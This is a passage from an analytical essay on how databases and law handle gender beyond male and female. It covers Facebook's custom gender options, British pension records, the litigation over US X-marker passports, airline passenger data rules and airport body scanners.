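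Broussard has summarised Facebook's categories as male, female or null, which fits both columns of the table. In Time she writes, less exactly, that Facebook sells users to advertisers "as only male or female" and that the software "literally nullifies" any other gender. That describes the user who chose "they", but Facebook counts the one who chose "she" as a woman, not as null. The sign-up page, at least, had improved by then, and Broussard found that it offered male, female and custom. New users still had to specify a gender in 2024, according to Android Authority's *How to create a new Facebook account* (2024).

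Bivens calls the translation misgendering. That seems fair for the "gender questioning" user, but the term doesn't fit everyone with a custom gender. Brielle Harrison, a Facebook engineer who worked on the project, told the Associated Press that she was changing her own setting from "Female" to "TransWoman". If she chose "she", the system would return "female", which is presumably what she would want. Facebook's rule is also better than the University of Vermont's odd and even ID numbers because it depends on something the user chose, although few users can have known how the company would use the pronoun.

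### Why only two values come out

Bivens writes that the database stores "female" for the user who chose "she". It must also store "gender questioning" somewhere, or the profile page couldn't display it. Her queries reveal the value that Facebook *gives out*. This further weakens the memory explanation, because Facebook was already storing the more detailed answer and withheld it from programs that requested the user's gender.

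Bivens argues that Facebook wrote the rule because advertisers want gender data in a binary format. She points to Facebook's 2012 prospectus for investors, which presented "authentic identity" as central to the service, and to the company's attempts to remove users who hadn't stated a binary gender. This evidence is circumstantial, since it shows what Facebook valued but not why its engineers wrote this rule.

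A more innocent, technical explanation was a decent reason for caution in 2014 but is much less convincing now. Thousands of outside programs expected "male", "female" or nothing, and 56 new values might have broken them, just as a new field for gender identity could break a university's housing program. But Meta breaks outside programs when it wants to. In April 2018 it stopped returning users' religion, politics, education and relationship status, and it regularly retires old versions of its interfaces, so it could add a third gender value if it saw a reason to. The commercial explanation looks better, though Meta may also have held back because giving out more detail would be dangerous.

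### The risk of being on record

When Facebook introduced the new options, it told the Associated Press that advertisers couldn't target people who declared themselves transgender or had recently changed their gender. The translation that hides nonbinary users from advertisers therefore also protects them. If advertisers could select trans women, a support group could reach them more easily, but so could a harasser.

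Bivens warns that finer categories increase a company's capacity for surveillance and may leave marginalised groups more vulnerable, and she says she isn't asking for better ad targeting. (She also connects Facebook's misgendering to hate crimes against trans people, but her database queries can't show such a link.) In *Facebook Opens Gender Options for Transgender and Gender Non-Conforming Users*, the National Center for Transgender Equality welcomed the change but warned that Facebook's Groups feature had outed young people to their parents and friends.

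The British files show how records can later be used for other purposes. The Ministry put everyone who wrote about a change of gender on a central handwritten list. By the 1960s the list had hundreds of names, and the Ministry shared it with the government's chief medical officers, who wanted it for research. By the time Ferguson died in 1974, his name was also on a secret register. The indicator applied only to trans people the Ministry knew about, so the accounts that failed the check belonged to people who had asked for help. Hicks estimates that hundreds, and likely thousands, of others never identified themselves to the government, and on this evidence they had good reason. Opening the archives created another risk, because the released files had the names of some officials blacked out but not those of the trans people. Hicks names only those who had already appeared in the newspapers.

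This is a serious objection to Broussard's call for more gender options, particularly in government records, where a later administration can reverse a policy after people have disclosed their gender under it. This happened with US passports marked X. But a binary record can also expose people. A trans man with a woman's name on his insurance card had to reveal his history to every new employer. After 1975 the Ministry refused to correct such cards but kept the indicator, which left trans people exposed and their gender unrecognized.

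Broussard also recommends optional questions and private editing, which reduce the danger. But these remedies deal with how an answer gets into a database, and she says much less about who may read it afterwards. An organisation that adds more options should also decide which staff and outside systems can see the answers, and whether to keep old answers. The people who wrote to the Ministry agreed to tell a pensions office about themselves, but had no say in whether doctors would study them.

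## Passports and state records: is the obstacle the database or the law?

Broussard's 2021 NeurIPS talk centered on the US passport, which had added X as a gender option that October. In her abstract, she asked what computational changes this required. The State Department had already partly answered that question in court while defending its refusal to issue a passport marked X.

The applicant, Dana Zzyym, is intersex, meaning born with anatomy or chromosomes that don't fit the typical definitions of male or female. The sex field on Zzyym's birth certificate was left blank until their parents decided to raise them as a boy. Their driver's licence listed them as female. On the passport form, Zzyym ticked neither box, wrote "intersex" and asked for an X. The Department offered a passport marked F to match the licence, or M if a doctor would certify that Zzyym had transitioned to male. Zzyym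 turned down both and sued.

### Five reasons for refusing an X

The Department gave five reasons for allowing only M and F. Bacharach (2020) wrote the ruling in *Zzyym v. Pompeo* for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges considered only whether the Department's own file from May 2017, when it last refused Zzyym, supported those reasons, not whether the policy was wise.

| The Department's reason | Ruling | Why |
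|---|---|---|
| Two options keep passports accurate, because original identity documents use two | Rejected | An intersex applicant has to give a wrong answer |
| Matching other agencies' records helps to find people who are ineligible for a passport | Accepted | Every federal database used M or F, so an X would never match |
| Two options make passport data useful to other agencies | Accepted | An X could complicate searches, for instance by police looking for a suspect |
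| Doctors disagree about who is intersex | Rejected | The Department cited no evidence, and nobody doubted that Zzyym was |
| A third option would take too much time and money | Rejected | The file had no estimate of either |

On accuracy, Bacharach compared the policy to labelling a jar of salt as sugar: "the label does not make the salt any sweeter".

The second and third reasons are closest to Broussard's technical explanation. Before issuing a passport, the Department checks other agencies' records for things like a drug-trafficking conviction or unpaid child support. An X would not match those records, and an employee would have to override the result by hand. The housing program that can't read a new gender field has the same problem, but here it affects many government agencies. Zzyym's lawyers replied that staff could match people by name, date of birth and social security number,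 and that the Department already accepted mismatches for trans applicants. The court thought this proved only that the Department could handle mismatches, not that it had to. That may be right as law, but it lets every agency justify keeping only two gender options by pointing to the other agencies' records.

The Department's file mentioned only "considerable" challenges regarding cost. After losing in the lower court, the Department estimated that changing its software would take 24 months and cost $11 million. The appeals court refused to consider these figures because they came too late. Nine states told the court that adding a third option to their own documents had taken negligible effort, and Colorado reported no cost. Their experience is a poor guide to passports, which contain a chip and depend on many connected systems. Still, $11 million is modest for a national government, given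 that NYU spent millions on its own records.

The international standard for machine-readable passports has allowed a printed X since 1999, with the character "<" in the machine-readable part, so the format of the passport wasn't the obstacle. The State Department acknowledged that it might be able to make one-time changes and put an X in its database for a single passport, but it declined, citing national security and foreign policy.

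The court ordered the Department to reconsider, without deciding whether the two surviving reasons were enough.

### Nine months to add, two days to remove

A new administration decided to offer the X, but in June 2021 Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the change "technologically complex" and said it would need extensive updates to computer systems (MPR News, 2021). The State Department issued its first X passport that October, before it had finished those updates, according to a statement in HSToday. Ordinary applicants could get one from 11 April 2022, but the Department said it was still working on passport cards, emergency passports and expedited applications (Pinedale Online, *US Passports can now use X for gender marker*, 2022). The Advocate (2022) reported that the X would reach other documents in 2023.

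Ordinary X passports became available a little over nine months after the announcement, and the whole job took around two years, so the 24-month estimate looks about right. This supports Broussard's points that the old systems slowed the change and that the Department managed it once its leaders wanted to.

President Trump took the opposite position on 20 January 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14168. It declares that the United States recognises two sexes and that nobody can change from one to the other. It defines a female as a person belonging, "at conception", to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as a person belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the small one. The State Department had no means of establishing anyone's sex at conception, so it used a simpler definition from the health department and generally relied on birth certificates. Court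 papers in the government's *Appendix* (2025) for the Supreme Court show that, two days after the order, the department told passport offices in the United States to stop issuing X passports and to print only the holder's sex at birth. By the end of the month, it had put older forms, with only M and F, back on its website. Existing X passports stayed valid until they expired.

Removing the X broke nothing because every connected program could already read M and F, so the speed of the reversal isn't evidence that adding the X was easy. The reversal does show that an institution can pay for the technical work, finish it, and still lose the result to a change of policy.

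The other half of the new policy is harder to attribute to legacy systems, because the field could already hold the M or F that trans people asked for. Since 1992 they had been able to get a passport with the one that matched their gender, at first with evidence of surgery, from 2010 with a doctor's certificate and from 2021 without medical evidence. In *Schlacter v. United States* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland describes one of them, a 55-year-old lawyer it calls David Doe, who had had an M on his passport for 19 years. He applied to renew it in January 2025 and got back an F.

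### *Orr v. Trump*

In February 2025, seven trans and nonbinary people sued in Massachusetts over the policy. In April, Judge Julia Kobick issued a preliminary injunction that protected six of them while the case continued. In June she extended it to most other trans and nonbinary people who needed a new passport.

The Department's instructions for following her order were rather makeshift. Applicants who wanted an X had to leave the sex field blank on the main form and tick X on a separate sheet. They couldn't renew online, "due to technical limitations". But Gay City News' *Federal appeals court refuses to stay injunction against Trump administration passport policy* reported that the passport office was again processing applications under the earlier rules, so the systems behind the form could apparently still handle an X.

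That ended on 6 November 2025, when the Supreme Court let the government enforce its policy while the case continued. The First Circuit's *Order dismissing appeal as moot* (2026) removed the injunction in June 2026 at the request of both sides. The plaintiffs had given it up so that the trial court could proceed with the case. The ACLU, the civil-liberties group that represents them, says on its *Orr v. Trump* page that the two sides will be exchanging evidence until at least spring 2027. As of December 2026, the Department issues no new X passports, and the trial court has not made a final ruling on whether the policy is lawful.

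The government makes three main arguments. First, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2025) describes sex as a "historical fact" about the passport holder and argues that gender identity is useless for identifying people because it is internal and can change. Second, the government argued in the trial court that all federal agencies should use the same definition of sex, because otherwise passport data would be of little use to other agencies. Third, it argues that the President has authority over passports, because a passport is a message from the United States to foreign governments and Congress has told the Secretary of State to issue passports under whatever rules the President prescribes. The Supreme Court found the government likely to win and compared printing someone's sex at birth to printing their country of birth.

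The plaintiffs answer that a passport has to identify its holder to strangers, and that a bearded man who shows one marked F reveals that he is trans. People also use passports to open bank accounts and start jobs. Of the twelve plaintiffs as of June 2025, six reported harassment when they had shown documents listing their sex at birth, and three had cancelled trips abroad. The plaintiffs argue that the policy violates their rights to equal protection, privacy and travel, and forces them to say something about themselves that they reject.

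The argument from authority is the government's best, because it doesn't depend on any facts about data. The Tenth Circuit had also found that the Department could legally insist on M or F, although it faulted the Department's reasons. The historical-fact argument has some merit as database design, because it specifies what the letter means, which the field Broussard learned to build did not, and because a fact about someone's birth never needs editing. But the comparison with country of birth works badly for Zzyym, whose birth certificate originally left the sex field blank.

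The argument for consistent data is much weaker. Kobick found no evidence that other agencies relied on the sex listed in passport records, or that different definitions had caused significant problems. A single definition also doesn't make one person's records agree. Doe had changed his licence, birth certificate and social security record to male years earlier, and his new passport contradicted them. Boston University's *Reminders to Reflect Binary Sex Marker on US Federal Applications and Forms* notes that the order does not direct states to change their own records. Such conflicts will therefore continue.

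### A rule stricter than the software

Airlines send the US border agency details of each international passenger, including sex, through a computer system called APIS. According to Papers, Please! (2025), a website about travel and privacy, the agency's regulations always required an M or F, even while the agency was accepting X. In a 2025 bulletin quoted by Gay Sonoma, the agency explained that its systems had accepted other characters "without returning an error response". It gave airlines 90 days' notice that this would stop. Since October 2025, an X has produced an error, and the airline has to send the record again with an M or F, as the University of Michigan warned its staff in *Customs and Border Protection is requiring binary sex indicators for international travel*.

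This is nearly the reverse of Broussard's student record. The old system could take a third value, and the agency changed it to enforce the binary. A traveller with a valid X passport can still fly, but the airline has to enter a letter that isn't on the passport.

### "The products of law"

The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman has an explanation that fits this case better than Broussard's does. In *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* (2023), Waldman argues that the harm to trans and nonbinary people isn't simply a feature of how engineers design technology. Law produces it, in three stages:

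1. **Collection.** Statutes require agencies to record sex or gender, often to verify identity or distribute benefits. Civil servants then write the forms, usually with two boxes because that seems like common sense, and later officials copy the old forms.
2. **Sharing.** Agreements between agencies and between states require them to exchange the data. Any agency that wants to take part needs data in the same format as everyone else's.
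3. **Use.** Laws and policies push agencies to automate in the name of efficiency. They buy software from companies that can keep its workings secret, and nobody examines what it assumes about gender.

Waldman based this on more than 12,000 government forms collected from state websites, agreements obtained through public-records requests, and interviews with lawyers and officials. The account of data sharing also matches the two reasons that survived in Zzyym's case, where the State Department's problem with an X came largely from other agencies' databases, which it could not redesign.

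Waldman's main example of the harm is Toby, the injured man from Colorado whose claim failed because his records didn't match. He spent seven months trying to correct this, making 25 phone calls, refiling 16 forms and sending two demand letters. When Waldman interviewed him in May 2022, he still had no compensation and described himself as "basically bankrupt". Colorado told the Tenth Circuit that it had added a third sex designation at no cost, but the new option did nothing about a fraud check that required every record to match.

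It's less clear that law explains everything that happened to Toby. The account of why the system refused him is his own, and even if it's correct, somebody chose to treat one mismatched letter as grounds for denial. The software could have ignored the letter or passed the claim to a clerk, as the British pensions ministry's computer did with the trans people it had marked. Unless a statute required the denial, that was a design decision. Waldman partly accepts this, arguing that civil servants have a lot of discretion over forms, contracts and software. But if those choices count as law, "law" covers almost anything an agency does. The passport cases raise the same problem. The Passport Act doesn't mention sex, and the executive decided both to introduce the X and to withdraw it while the same statute was in force.

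In Time, Broussard calls computer systems "sociotechnical", meaning that they encode social norms in their technical architecture. A statute is a written social norm, so she could accept Waldman's whole account as a description of where those norms come from. She also writes that whether systems *will* change depends on organisations' priorities and on what people choose to invest. If the "will" in her phrase "will and funding" includes the will of legislators and presidents, the passport reversal is not a counterexample to her claim.

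This makes the claim defensible but less useful as advice. At NYU, the people who needed persuading controlled the university's budget and could commission the work themselves. But at the State Department in 2026, even a programmer with unlimited funds who wanted to help couldn't give a nonbinary applicant an X marker. For connected government records, Waldman's account better explains what has to change first.

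Broussard and Waldman differ less in their recommendations than in their explanations. Broussard first asks whether a form needs a gender question at all, and Waldman similarly wants the state to show that it needs the information before collecting it. US passports didn't require a sex marker until 1976, which suggests that they could work without one, although the plaintiffs in *Orr* didn't ask for that.

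### The scanner at Detroit airport

Broussard's airport example has no stored record to correct. She takes it from *Design Justice*, a book by Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher and designer who set off the body scanner at Detroit Metro Airport and had known that they would. On some of these machines, the process worked like this:

1. As the traveller walked through, an officer pressed a pink or a blue button, for female or male.
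2. The machine scanned the traveller's body, and its software compared the shape with what it expected for that sex.
3. If some part of the body looked wrong, the software raised an alarm and an officer searched the traveller by hand.

Costanza-Chock's breasts were too pronounced for the male setting, and their groin didn't fit the female one, so the scanner would raise an alarm whichever button the officer pressed. An X passport wouldn't have helped, since there was no third button. Old computers are also a poor explanation, because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, introduced the scanners in 2010, long after memory had become cheap.

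In March 2022 the TSA announced that it would replace the software with a gender-neutral version, so officers would no longer have to choose a sex for each traveller. Not asking the question is Broussard's simplest remedy. The new software wouldn't necessarily help the other travellers she mentions, whose turbans, headscarves, prostheses or hair also set off the machines.
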